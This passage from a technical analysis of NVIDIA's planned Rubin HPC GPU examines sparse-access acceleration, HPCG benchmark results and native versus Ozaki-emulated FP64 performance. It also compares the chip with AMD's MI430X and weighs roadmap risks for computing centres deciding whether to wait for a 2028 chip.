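That is a 51-fold increase in throughput from software alone, although the program didn't become 51 times faster, because the new method also moves a considerable amount of data it doesn't need. If a future NVIDIA benchmark compares a carefully reorganised program on Rubin HPC with a carelessly written one on an older GPU, much of the gain will come from the software.

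### What the hardware might be

Architecture papers from 2025 and 2026 describe several ways to speed up scattered access. NVIDIA has not linked Rubin HPC to any of them, so any claim that the chip uses one is conjecture.

One candidate is hardware gather, in which a program supplies a list of positions and a separate circuit collects the values. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) studies a version that feeds the collected values to the core as a continuous stream. *DARE* (2025) adds gather and scatter instructions to a matrix unit, so the unit can load rows from unrelated addresses and multiply them as if they were stored together. Cerebras's wafer-scale chip can already combine a gather with arithmetic and complete one such operation every two cycles on average, according to *A System Level Compiler for Massively-Parallel,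 Spatial, Dataflow Architectures* (2025). But each Cerebras core keeps its data in its own local memory, so that rate is a poor guide to the performance of a GPU that has to fetch from HBM.

Hardware gather reduces the number of load instructions, but on a large sparse matrix, memory usually limits speed more than instruction count does. The hardware would therefore help mainly by starting more reads at once.

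A prefetcher reduces the delay by fetching values before the program needs them. Ordinary prefetchers rely on regular steps through memory, so they fail on scattered reads. An indirect prefetcher reads ahead in the list of column numbers, works out which vector elements the program will need and requests them early. *Choreographer* (2025), a framework for studying small tasks that run inside the cache system, cites two such designs, IMP from 2015 and Prodigy from 2021. *DARE* uses a related method called runahead, in which the processor continues past a stalled read to find and start later ones. These methods don't reduce the number of bytes moved, so in the example above, even a perfect prefetcher could only bring a slow program up to the limit of 0.9 TFLOPS.

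Finer memory access would raise that limit. If the chip moved only the 8 bytes needed, the limit would rise from 0.9 to 1.9 TFLOPS, or 2.2 times as high, while 25% more HBM bandwidth would raise it only to 1.1 TFLOPS. The gain would fall to 1.4 times if the cache already served three quarters of the vector reads, and to 1.2 times if it served 90%. Finer access would also be hard to build because HBM itself delivers data in bursts (32 bytes in HBM3), so NVIDIA would need different memory as well as a different GPU.

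Larger caches could raise the limit by up to 3.7 times by cutting memory traffic from 44 bytes per nonzero to 12. They are also the most conventional option, since NVIDIA enlarged the level-2 cache from 40 MB in the A100 to 50 MB in the H800. A 50 MB cache can hold at most about six million FP64 values, fewer than a 200 × 200 × 200 grid requires. Doubling it would help programs whose vectors are slightly too large to fit, but not a program that reads irregularly from 10 GB of data.

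NVIDIA could also adapt the Tensor Cores to matrices with irregular zeros. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) criticizes an earlier proposal to do this on the V100 because it marks the nonzeros with a bitmap, which works poorly once most of the matrix is zero. A bitmap needs one bit for every position, so a row with a million columns and 27 nonzeros takes 125,000 bytes, compared with 108 bytes for a list of column numbers. Adding ordinary Tensor Cores would not help either, because programs that wait for memory can't use the extra arithmetic. *Can Tensor Cores Benefit Memory-Bound Kernels?* (2025) concludes that Tensor Cores do not benefit such programs.

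Purpose-built hardware gives some idea of how much is achievable. *SUSpMV* (2026) describes a circuit that computes only sparse matrix-vector products, on a reprogrammable chip with HBM. It was 45% faster than an earlier design of the same kind, or 79% faster when the matrix entries were also shuffled. On average it used only 52% of the available memory bandwidth, though it came close to the maximum in the best case. The running time closely followed the amount of data given to the busiest unit, so uneven division of the work was one cause of the low average. Better access to memory wouldn't fix that unevenness on a GPU either.

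### What HPCG results show

The High Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) is the best-known public test of sparse calculation. It solves a large system of equations with a sparse matrix and spends most of its time on steps like the product above. HPCG (2025) presents it as a complement to High Performance Linpack, the dense-matrix benchmark that determines the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers.

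The HPCG list of November 2025 gives each system's result as a share of its theoretical peak. The table shows a selection.

| System | Processor | HPCG result (TFLOPS) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 17,410 | 0.6% |
| Alps | NVIDIA GH200 (Hopper) | 3,671 | 0.6% |
| Discovery 6 | NVIDIA GH200 (Hopper) | 2,580 | 1.2% |
| ABCI 3.0 | NVIDIA H200 (Hopper) | 2,446 | 1.3% |
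| Selene | NVIDIA A100 | 1,623 | 2.0% |
| CHIE-4 | NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 3,761 | 2.5% |
| HiPerGator AI | NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 549 | 2.9% |
| Earth Simulator | NEC vector processor | 748 | 5.6% |

Dense arithmetic comes much closer to the peak. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 36.3 TFLOPS for FP64 matrix multiplication on a B200, or 91% of its 40 TFLOPS peak. GPUs don't currently lead the HPCG ranking. In the June 2026 results in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), LineShine, a Chinese system built from 304-core processors, took the lead with 22,005 TFLOPS, only 1% of its Linpack result. TOP500 (2026) reports no changes among the ten largest systems in November.

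The Blackwell results suggest that reading the matrix itself, more than scattered vector reads, keeps these percentages low, and that sparse data acceleration would do little to raise them. With 8 TB/s of bandwidth and 12 bytes of matrix data per nonzero, a B200 could reach at most 1.33 TFLOPS, or 3.3% of its peak, even if vector reads used no bandwidth. The B200 systems in the table reached 2.5% and 2.9%, about 75% and 87% of that limit. If each vector value had required fetching its own sector, they couldn't have passed 0.9%.

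The calculation is rough, because HPCG includes other steps and chip makers store the matrix in their own formats. But the caches must be supplying most of the vector values. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports a run on a system of H100 GPUs with 55.9 billion unknowns and 1.51 trillion nonzeros, which is 27 per row. Each cell of a regular grid is linked to itself and its 26 neighbours, so the program soon needs the same vector values again. HPCG is slow mainly because it does very little arithmetic on each byte of the matrix, so a feature that only improves scattered reads would leave most of the matrix traffic in place.

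These results also imply that a B200 can sustain 6 to 7 TB/s. The Blackwell microbenchmarks reached only 4.14 TB/s on a simple bandwidth test, 52% of the specified figure, but according to the paper, larger arrays would be needed to approach the peak. That 52% is therefore not a sound basis for lowering estimates of Rubin HPC's bandwidth.

Applying the same 75 to 87% to standard Rubin gives 2.4 to 2.8 TFLOPS per GPU, or 7 to 8% of its FP64 peak. That would be a higher share than the Earth Simulator's, partly because standard Rubin has a lower FP64 peak than Blackwell. A chip maker can raise the share of peak by reducing the peak, so HPCG speed per GPU is a better comparison for buyers. Whole-system results also depend on the network and the software. Alps and Discovery 6 use the same type of NVIDIA superchip, but one reached twice the other's share of peak.

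Speeds also need to be labelled as initial or validated, because only validated results are comparable. The H100 system initially ran at 437 TFLOPS, but its validated result was 396, partly because the benchmark deducts the extra steps that an optimised version may need to reach the answer.

### Tests that would show whether it works

A simple first test is to read 8-byte values at random from a dataset far larger than the cache. With 32-byte sectors, at most a quarter of the bandwidth can carry useful data, which is 4.8 TB/s on standard Rubin. If Rubin HPC delivered more than a quarter of its own HBM bandwidth as useful data, it would have to be moving data in pieces smaller than 32 bytes. If it only came closer to a quarter than standard Rubin does, NVIDIA would have reduced the delay, but each 8-byte read would still move 32 bytes.

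A test closer to real work would run a sparse matrix product twice, once with the nonzeros of each row in neighbouring columns and once with them moved to random columns. The arithmetic and the matrix size stay the same. On a GPU with 32-byte sectors, the wasted bytes alone can make the random version 3.7 times slower (44 / 12). Finer access would cut the slowdown to about 1.7 times (20 / 12). The comparison needs only one chip, so differences in bandwidth or core count between generations can't distort it.

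Results for HPCG or a complete simulation should be compared with the increase in bandwidth. If Rubin HPC has 25% more bandwidth than standard Rubin and runs a code 25% faster, sparse data acceleration has probably contributed nothing. If the code runs twice as fast, something besides bandwidth has helped, which could be sparse data acceleration, a larger cache or a better library.

Buyers should also ask whether existing programs benefit from the acceleration without changes. NVIDIA might make it available only through new instructions or through CUDA-X libraries such as cuSPARSE. Many research groups write their own sparse routines and would then have to rewrite them or switch to the library.

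Sparse data acceleration does not help dense matrix multiplication, which is limited by arithmetic, or large Fourier transforms spread over many nodes, which are limited by the network. Programs that read long arrays in order already use every byte they fetch, so they need more bandwidth instead. This is probably true of most stencils on regular grids, although NVIDIA lists stencils among the routines it expects to speed up. Programs whose working data fits in the cache have little HBM traffic to save.

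## Judging double-precision performance without a published figure

Memory limits the speed of most sparse and stencil code, so faster FP64 arithmetic does little to speed it up. Other programs depend directly on FP64 speed, which NVIDIA has not published for Rubin HPC. An estimate has to start from NVIDIA's earlier chips and separate FP64 arithmetic done in hardware from FP64 arithmetic that software emulates with lower-precision operations.

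### How rounding errors build up

Suppose a simulation advances its clock by 0.1 seconds per step for a million steps. The clock should end at 100,000 seconds. In FP32 it ends at about 100,958, which is 16 minutes fast. In FP64 the error is about a millionth of a second.

The FP32 clock drifts because the gaps between the numbers it can represent widen as the numbers grow. Above 65,536 seconds, the gap is 1/128 of a second. A step of 0.1 seconds equals 12.8 gaps, which the computer rounds to 13, so the clock advances 0.1016 seconds instead of 0.1. Every step in that range has an error in the same direction, so the errors accumulate.

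A programmer can fix this clock by multiplying the step number by 0.1, or by keeping the lost digits in a second variable. Doing the same for every temperature and pressure in a large model takes much more work, and FP64 usually makes it unnecessary. AMD, which uses FP64 performance as a selling point for its chips, makes the same argument in a white paper, using climate models as its main example.

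### Native FP64 from Hopper to Rubin

A GPU can have two native FP64 speeds. The vector speed applies to ordinary arithmetic, in which each lane works on its own pair of numbers, and the matrix speed applies to matrix multiplication on Tensor Cores. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* points out that programmers have not moved all code to Tensor Cores and that some of it has to run on the vector units.

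| GPU | Vector FP64 (TFLOPS) | Matrix FP64 (TFLOPS) | Vector FP64 as a share of FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | 34 | 67 | 1/2 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 40 | 37 to 40 | 1/2 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 1.2 to 1.3 | no separate figure | about 1/64 |
| Standard Rubin | 33 | about 32 (calculated) | 1/4 |

According to The Next Platform, vector FP64 performance on NVIDIA's GPUs rose 8.3 times between 2012 and 2020, and the H100 then raised it another 3.5 times. It has hardly changed since. The ratio of standard Rubin's FP64 speed to its FP32 speed implies 32 FP64 lanes in each SM, compared with 64 in the H100. That makes 7,168 lanes on the whole chip, fewer than the H100's 8,448, so Rubin matches the H100's FP64 speed only because its clock is faster.

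The Blackwell Ultra figures come from *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026). Satoshi Matsuoka directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science, which runs Japan's largest public supercomputers, and argues in favour of emulation. The paper nevertheless shows how severely low FP64 throughput can limit a chip's performance. A simple FP64 stencil performs about 0.5 operations per byte, so the B300's 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth could support 4 TFLOPS, but its arithmetic units can deliver only 1.3 TFLOPS.

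NVIDIA's product page gives a single FP64 figure for standard Rubin, and the matrix figure in the table comes from a speed test. NVIDIA (2026) reports that emulated FP64 matrix multiplication on standard Rubin reaches up to 175 TFLOPS and is 5.5 times as fast as the native version. If both numbers come from the same matrix size, the native version runs at 175 / 5.5, or about 32 TFLOPS. Native matrix multiplication would then be about half as fast as the H100's peak, a larger drop than in the vector figures.

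Published comparisons often mix native and emulated numbers. Digital Citizen's *AMD MI430X targets 200 TFLOPs of FP64 performance for future supercomputers* lists matrix FP64 of 67 TFLOPS for Hopper, 150 for Blackwell and 200 for Rubin. The increase doesn't show steady hardware progress, because the Hopper number is native and the Rubin number is emulated. The Blackwell number is almost certainly emulated too, since NVIDIA measured 147 TFLOPS for emulation on the GB200.

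### Checking the claim of 5 petaflops per rack

In a June press release, NVIDIA (2026) advertised "5 petaflops of native FP64" for a Vera Rubin supercomputing rack with up to 144 GPUs. At 33 TFLOPS each, 144 GPUs give 4,752 TFLOPS, or 4.75 petaflops. NVIDIA rounded this up by about 5%, and the claim otherwise agrees with the figure for one chip.

The sum also shows that the "144 GPUs" are packages. If NVIDIA had been counting dies, as it once planned to, the rack would hold 72 packages and deliver only 2.4 petaflops.

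The same press release lists 7 exaflops (7,000 petaflops) of "AI for science". That roughly matches 144 × 50 petaflops of four-bit NVFP4 arithmetic and doesn't indicate double-precision performance.

### How the Ozaki scheme works

Tensor Cores process low-precision numbers far faster than high-precision ones. *Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (2026) lists 37 TFLOPS for FP64 on the B200's Tensor Cores and 4,500 for 8-bit formats, a ratio of about 120. If software can build one FP64 matrix product from fewer than about 120 products of 8-bit matrices, it can in principle run faster than the native FP64 hardware.

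The Ozaki scheme does this in three steps, which *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) sets out for a version on 8-bit Tensor Cores:

1. Split each matrix into several matrices of short numbers, called slices. One holds the leading digits of every entry, the next holds the following digits, and so on.
2. Multiply the slices of one matrix by the slices of the other on Tensor Cores. The slices are short enough that these products involve no rounding.
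3. Add the results, shifting each to its proper place.

For example, hardware that handles only two digits at a time can multiply 12.34 by 56.78 if the numbers are split into 12 + 0.34 and 56 + 0.78. The four products of these slices are 672, 9.36, 19.04 and 0.2652, which add up to 700.6652, the exact answer.

FP64 has 53 significant bits, so seven 8-bit slices cover them. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other takes 49 matrix products, but a program can skip those too small to affect the result and compute only 28. The arithmetic stays exact because two 8-bit numbers multiply to at most 16 bits, and a 32-bit running total can add tens of thousands of such products without overflowing.

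A newer version, Ozaki-II, needs fewer products because it works with remainders instead of slices. It first scales the inputs to whole numbers. To multiply 12 by 23, it could take the remainders of both after division by 7, 11 and 13, and multiply those:

| Divisor | Remainder of 12 | Remainder of 23 | Remainder of their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 12 | 10 | 3 |

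The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that only one number from 0 to 1,000 leaves the remainders 3, 1 and 3. That number is 276, which is 12 × 23. Doubling the number of digits roughly doubles the number of divisors, whereas it quadruples the number of slice products in the original scheme.

Both versions use one scaling factor for each row of the first matrix and one for each column of the second. If a row contains both 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>−10</sup>, a fixed number of slices can cut off the small value completely. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix arithmetic library, therefore includes Automatic Dynamic Precision, which adjusts how many bits the emulation keeps.

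### NVIDIA's figure of 200 TFLOPS and recent tests

*NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* (Mujtaba) reproduces an early NVIDIA table that lists standard Rubin at 33 TFLOPS for plain FP64 and an emulated 200 TFLOPS for "FP64 DGEMM" (double-precision matrix multiplication). *Ozaki 2.5* (Matsuoka, 2026) notes that NVIDIA described the 200 TFLOPS figure as a preliminary "up to" value and did not publish the algorithm or the matrix sizes. NVIDIA's current product page has no FP64 DGEMM row, and the 175 TFLOPS NVIDIA reported in November is 12.5% below the earlier figure.

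Matrix size matters because splitting the inputs takes time on the GPU's ordinary integer units, and multiplying large matrices reuses each converted value many more times than multiplying small ones. Matsuoka's model suggests that 200 TFLOPS corresponds to outputs of roughly 500 to 900 rows and columns, and that performance would level off at about 235 TFLOPS for large square matrices. These projections are for a version that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers. They may not apply to NVIDIA's library, which uses a different method on Rubin.

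That route uses TI16, a number format new in Rubin. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах* (2026) describes it as a signed 12-bit integer ranging from −2047 to 2047. An FP64 number would then need five slices instead of seven. NVIDIA needed a format like this because Mujtaba's table gives Rubin only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, compared with 4,500 trillion for the B200.

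NVIDIA's November tests used Ozaki-II in real programs as well as in isolation:

| Test | Standard Rubin | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 matrix multiplication | 5.5 times native | 3.9 times native |
| Quantum chemistry (CCSD), whole run, full FP64 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Quantum chemistry (CCSD), whole run, mixed precision | 5 times | 3.5 times |
| BerkeleyGW (materials science), compared with native complex matrix multiplication | 6.6 times | 3.9 times |

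The whole-run result for quantum chemistry is the most useful to a buyer. If matrix multiplication became 5.5 times as fast but the whole program only twice as fast, multiplication took about 61% of the original running time. CCSD is one of the codes best suited to emulation, so most others will gain less.

Large speedups over native FP64 often reflect slow native hardware. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Hoefler (2026) searched for the combinations of divisors that need the fewest low-precision products, and measured speeds up to 83 times native FP64 on a B300. The B300's native rate is 1.2 to 1.3 TFLOPS, so 83 times that is 100 to 108 TFLOPS, less than NVIDIA gets from a GB200.

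The evidence that emulation is accurate is good but comes largely from NVIDIA. In an earlier test of cuBLAS, NVIDIA ran the materials code Quantum Espresso 1.5 times as fast from start to finish, with results that agreed to 12 significant digits. Matsuoka cautions that the accuracy proof for the 8-bit floating-point version assumes each scaled input is rounded to the nearest whole number, but the existing implementation cuts off the remaining digits instead, so its accuracy is still unproven.

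### Where emulation does not help

The Ozaki scheme speeds up matrix-matrix multiplication. It makes up for the work of splitting the inputs by using each piece many times. Vector operations use each number only once or twice, which is too little to make up for the splitting, and sparse products have the same problem.

AMD raised this objection at SC26, arguing that Ozaki schemes suit less than 10% of HPC workloads and triple memory use, according to *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026). The 10% figure is a rival's estimate, and it counts workloads rather than computing time. A few chemistry codes can fill much of a centre's schedule. The amount of extra memory depends on the software. A program that stores all its slices needs much more space, but Matsuoka describes designs that create slices on the chip as needed and never write them to HBM.

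Matsuoka argues that 8-bit arithmetic can handle most FP64 matrix work but concedes much of AMD's point about sparse code. With current conversion overhead, sparse matrix-vector products in the model go back to the native FP64 units. A large three-dimensional Fourier transform on a B300 would take 4.9 to 6.7 times as long as its memory traffic requires. Matsuoka proposes extra conversion hardware to fix this, but no current chip has it.

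NVIDIA has responded partly by defending the accuracy of emulation. Dan Ernst, its senior director of supercomputing products, said of emulation, "it's still FP64. It's not mixed precision" (TechBriefly, 2026). According to Dataconomy, Ernst considers it at least as accurate as Tensor Core hardware, while AMD's Nicholas Malaya doubts that good benchmark results will carry over to physical simulations.

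None of that helps programs that don't multiply matrices. For those, NVIDIA points to Rubin's native FP64 units, which cuBLAS also switches to for small matrices. The figures support NVIDIA to some extent, because memory bandwidth can limit these programs before the FP64 units do. At 19.2 TB/s, standard Rubin can supply an FP64 stencil with data fast enough for only 9.6 TFLOPS, less than a third of what its native units can do. The objection is strongest for vector code that performs many operations on each value, because neither emulation nor faster memory will speed it up.

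### AMD's Instinct MI430X

AMD, by contrast, has emphasized native FP64 in the Instinct MI430X, a GPU for simulation and government AI projects. AMD projects 288 TFLOPS of native vector FP64, 8.7 times the standard Rubin's 33 TFLOPS, along with 432 GB of HBM4 and 23.3 TB/s of bandwidth. AMD's previous top model, the MI355X, reaches 78.6 TFLOPS, according to heise online's *Back to basics*.

The 288 figure is an engineering projection from July 2026 for a chip that customers can't yet buy. In May, AMD (2026) projected "more than 200". AMD's comparison also uses standard Rubin's old bandwidth of 22 TB/s, which gives the MI430X a 6% lead in bandwidth, but the lead is 21% against Rubin's current 19.2 TB/s.

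AMD promoted the MI430X at SC26 before releasing it. According to TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*, AMD aims to ship the first units in early 2027. Two days after the Rubin HPC announcement, Guyot (2026), in *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre*, still expected the chip in 2027. Three supercomputers are due to use it: Discovery at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, planned for 2028, and Alice Recoque and Herder in Europe. AMD expects Alice Recoque, in France, to exceed one exaflop on the Linpack benchmark.

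An exaflop of peak vector FP64 would take about 3,500 MI430X GPUs or 30,000 standard Rubins. For a program limited by memory bandwidth, the difference would be far smaller, close to the 21% difference in the GPUs' bandwidth.

### A range for Rubin HPC

The estimates below use the hypothetical chip with 392 SMs, which would reach 228 TFLOPS in FP32 at standard Rubin's clock. They differ in how much FP64 hardware NVIDIA puts beside the CUDA cores.

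| What NVIDIA might do | Vector FP64 (TFLOPS) | Compared with Blackwell's 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut FP64 to 1/64 of FP32, as in Blackwell Ultra | 3.6 | 0.09 |
| Keep the same total as standard Rubin | 33 | 0.8 |
| Keep the same amount per SM as standard Rubin | 58 | 1.4 |
| Return to half of FP32, as in Hopper and Blackwell | 114 | 2.9 |

The best single guess is 58 TFLOPS, because reaching it requires no change to the balance of the SM. A clock 15% lower would reduce the figure to about 49 TFLOPS.

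NVIDIA has good reasons to aim higher. It is selling the chip for simulation against a competitor that advertises FP64 above all, and 114 TFLOPS would make "3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell" roughly true in FP64 as well as FP32. But NVIDIA would have to double the FP64 lanes in every SM, which would leave less space for Tensor Cores and caches. It also published new emulation results three days before announcing Rubin HPC, so it does not appear to be abandoning emulation.

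A cut to 3.6 TFLOPS is very unlikely. The chip's 24 TB/s of memory bandwidth could support an FP64 stencil at 12 TFLOPS, so at 3.6 TFLOPS the arithmetic units would limit one of the routines NVIDIA says the chip will accelerate. Keeping the total at 33 TFLOPS is more plausible if NVIDIA needs the space for something else. A sensible planning range is therefore 33 to 114 TFLOPS, with more weight on the lower half.

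Even the top of that range is well below AMD's 288. To match that figure at the same clock, the GPU would need about 162 FP64 lanes per SM, more than the 128 CUDA cores each SM has.

Emulated FP64 performance depends on the Tensor Cores. If their number increased along with the SMs, standard Rubin's 175 TFLOPS would become about 306 on Rubin HPC. If NVIDIA doubled the CUDA cores per SM and included only 784 Tensor Cores, the figure would fall to about 153. Rubin HPC could therefore be faster than standard Rubin in native FP64 but slower in emulated matrix multiplication. Buyers should ask for separate native and emulated figures, and for the matrix sizes used to measure the emulated one.

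### Which applications would notice

The next table uses the roofline formula to calculate upper limits on the speed of FP64 code, in TFLOPS. The Rubin HPC values are based on an assumed memory bandwidth of 24 TB/s, near the low end of the plausible range.

| Type of routine | Operations per byte | Standard Rubin | Rubin HPC with 58 TFLOPS | Rubin HPC with 114 TFLOPS | MI430X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
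| Sparse matrix times vector | 0.17 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Seven-point stencil | 0.5 | 9.6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Vector code with heavy arithmetic | 10 | 33 | 58 | 114 | 233 |

Much of climate modelling and fluid dynamics resembles the first two rows, where it makes no difference whether Rubin HPC has 58 or 114 TFLOPS. Genomic analysis mostly compares letters and counts, so it barely uses FP64.

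The third row covers programs that do many calculations on a few stored values. Examples include combustion models that calculate hundreds of reaction rates in every cell, and some financial simulations if the bank requires FP64. The running time of these programs could differ by a factor of two or more depending on the missing figure. Quantum chemistry and some materials codes depend instead on matrix multiplication, so emulation may work well for them.

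A centre that doesn't know which kind of code it has can run it on a B200 and a B300 with emulation switched off. Both have 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but the B200 has about thirty times as much native FP64. A program that runs equally fast on both would not run faster with more FP64. If it runs eight times slower on the B300, it uses at most about 10 of the B200's 40 TFLOPS, so something other than FP64 limits it on the B200. Only a slowdown approaching thirty times would show that the program could use all the FP64 NVIDIA might add.

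## Deciding whether to plan around a 2028 chip

NVIDIA expects to make Rubin HPC available in 2028 but hasn't named a quarter, so the expected wait from the announcement is between 14 and 25 months. A computing centre has to decide whether to hold its money that long for a chip it can't test yet or buy one that is already available for testing.

### A Rubin chip in Feynman's year

NVIDIA's roadmap already includes another GPU for 2028, Rubin's successor Feynman. The company updated its data-center roadmap in March 2026 to run through that year, with a new GPU architecture every year (Oladimeji, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reports that Feynman will use stacked dies and that NVIDIA is also preparing a new CPU, Rosa. In August, DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor* still listed Feynman for 2028 and named TSMC's A16 as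 its manufacturing process.

Rubin HPC may therefore reach customers at about the same time as the newer Feynman generation. It could still be a good choice for simulation, since NVIDIA may give Feynman as little double-precision hardware as it gave Blackwell Ultra. Staying with the Vera Rubin platform should help NVIDIA keep to its date, because the CPU and much of the system around the chip already exist.

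ServerNews describes the announcement as formally a return to traditional scientific computing after years of concentrating on AI, but warns that much could change before 2028, including NVIDIA's plans.

Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief and interim chief executive, said "our roadmap is on track" in the quarterly results published the day after the announcement. She did not mention Rubin HPC or Feynman, so the remark adds little support for the 2028 date.

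The reported delay to Kyber, the rack for Rubin Ultra, is more relevant because that rack was also due to use NVLink 7. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026) reports a delay of about a year, from 2027 to 2028. Tom's Hardware attributes it to the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack. A four-GPU node shouldn't need that board, so the same fault wouldn't necessarily delay Rubin HPC. But with Kyber delayed, Rubin HPC buyers could be among the first to use NVLink 7, with little experience from other sites to draw on.

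### What happened to Rubin CPX

Rubin CPX shows how much a specialised chip on this platform can change after NVIDIA announces it. NVIDIA introduced it in September 2025 for "prefill", the stage in which a language model reads its input before answering. According to *Rubin CPX*, a page of technical notes, NVIDIA planned to give the chip 128 GB of GDDR7 memory, which is cheaper than HBM, and release it at the end of 2026.

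Six months later, Rubin CPX was gone from the roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang didn't mention it in his keynote at GTC, NVIDIA's conference, and that it wasn't in the slides. The same day, NVIDIA (2026) listed five kinds of Vera Rubin rack, including one for processors based on technology from Groq, but none for CPX.

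NVIDIA's explanations did not quite match. ServeTheHome reports that company representatives at a press session more or less dismissed CPX and said they were concentrating on the Groq processors, though NVIDIA never officially announced its cancellation. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* reports that Ian Buck, the executive now promoting Rubin HPC, said NVIDIA had postponed rather than dropped the idea, and that something similar might return with Feynman.

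Around the start of September 2026, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that NVIDIA had restarted the Rubin CPX project. 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* says the new version would have 168 GB of HBM4 and its own racks, with production from the first quarter of 2027. On 17 November, HardverFokusz.hu wrote that NVIDIA had confirmed the cancellation of CPX. Both reports are second-hand. They could both be right if NVIDIA has cancelled the GDDR7 design and is building the HBM4 one.

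A customer who planned around CPX in 2025 would have had to change plans at least once, and perhaps three times, within 14 months. The cause was apparently a change of strategy, which technical analysis of the chip would not have predicted.

NVIDIA's main products have kept their dates better. In mid-2025 the company promised Vera Rubin for the second half of 2026, and the NVL72 rack had shipped by November, though with less bandwidth than NVIDIA had advertised in January. The changes to CPX, Kyber and (reportedly) the four-die Rubin Ultra affected more specialised or ambitious products.

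Rubin HPC has more in common with that second group. It will also compete with NVIDIA's AI chips for memory. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that an HBM shortage has led NVIDIA to test versions of Rubin Ultra with much less memory than planned. A shortage that lasted into 2028 could also reduce Rubin HPC's memory or its supply. A sensible plan should still work if the chip arrives a year late and with a weaker specification.

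### Will AI agents need more simulation?

NVIDIA's case for building the chip is that AI agents would increase the demand for simulations. According to TechSpot, NVIDIA expects that a team using agents will be able to consider many more possible materials, molecules and designs than its members could by themselves. Researchers have to simulate each candidate before they pay for a physical experiment or prototype.

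If AI makes ideas easier to propose, testing them may well become the bottleneck in research. A faster GPU shortens tests done by simulation, but not laboratory experiments. A chemist with a long list of compounds to synthesise would get little from Rubin HPC, and faster simulation could even lengthen that list by producing more candidates for the laboratory.

How much a faster chip helps depends on the share of the research cycle that simulation takes up. Suppose an agent's cycle lasts ten days, with eight days of simulation and two days for everything else, such as choosing candidates and checking results. If the simulations run three times as fast, the eight days become 2.7 and the whole cycle takes 4.7:

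speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 3) = 2.14

This is Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up of a program when only part of it gets faster. The next table applies it to other cases. The last row adds a 20-day laboratory test to the ten-day cycle, which reduces simulation's share to 27%.

| Share of the cycle spent on simulation | Simulation 1.5 times as fast | Simulation 3 times as fast | Instant simulation |
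|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.36 | 2.14 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2.0 |
| 27% | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.36 |

NVIDIA claims the factor of three relative to Blackwell, and Lilly reproduces that claim. A laboratory that already has standard Rubin should expect a smaller factor, and 1.5 is a reasonable illustration.

Amdahl's law describes one cycle at a time, but an agent that screens 10,000 unrelated molecules can simulate many of them at once. For that work, three ordinary GPUs are as good as one three times as fast, so the centre should compare price and electricity per simulation. A faster GPU has an advantage over several slower ones when each result determines the next simulation, which is the case Buck describes.

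Software can also cut the number of simulations. If an AI model can approximate a simulation well enough to reject nine candidates out of ten, the agent needs only a tenth as many full simulations. That would save more computing time than the threefold speed-up NVIDIA claims.

### How long supercomputers take to arrive

Laboratories often choose a chip before it exists. In mid-2025, Harris's *The Blue Lion Supercomputer Will Run on NVIDIA Vera Rubin* confirmed that the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany would use a platform that NVIDIA did not expect to launch for another year. A month earlier, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California had announced Doudna, a supercomputer also based on Vera Rubin. Los Alamos National Laboratory followed later that year with Mission, a machine for nuclear weapons work. NVIDIA did not disclose Mission's expected performance at the time, according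 to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

| Machine | Choice of Vera Rubin made public | Expected in service |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Lion (Leibniz) | Mid-2025 | 2027 |
| Doudna (Berkeley Lab) | Mid-2025 | 2026, as Harris put it then |
| Mission (Los Alamos) | Late 2025 | 2027 |

In June 2026 NVIDIA described Doudna as still being under construction and gave no opening date.

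Large laboratories usually see confidential specifications before they sign and can negotiate over what happens if a chip falls short of them, so these examples don't show that a smaller centre can safely commit to Rubin HPC now. A centre that is seriously considering Rubin HPC should ask NVIDIA or a server maker for a confidential briefing.

The examples do help estimate when a Rubin HPC machine could open. NVIDIA expected server makers to offer NVL4 systems with standard Rubin in the last quarter of 2026, so a machine that opens in 2027 would follow by up to 15 months. With the same delay after a 2028 release, a Rubin HPC machine could open as late as early 2030. For a centre that won't be among the first to receive the chip, 2029 is a more realistic planning date than 2028.

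### Buying now, buying AMD or waiting

Standard Rubin is the easiest choice to evaluate, because a centre can run its own programs on it before paying. Existing CUDA code should need little work to run on it. Standard Rubin's main weakness for simulation is that its native FP64 is slower than Blackwell's.

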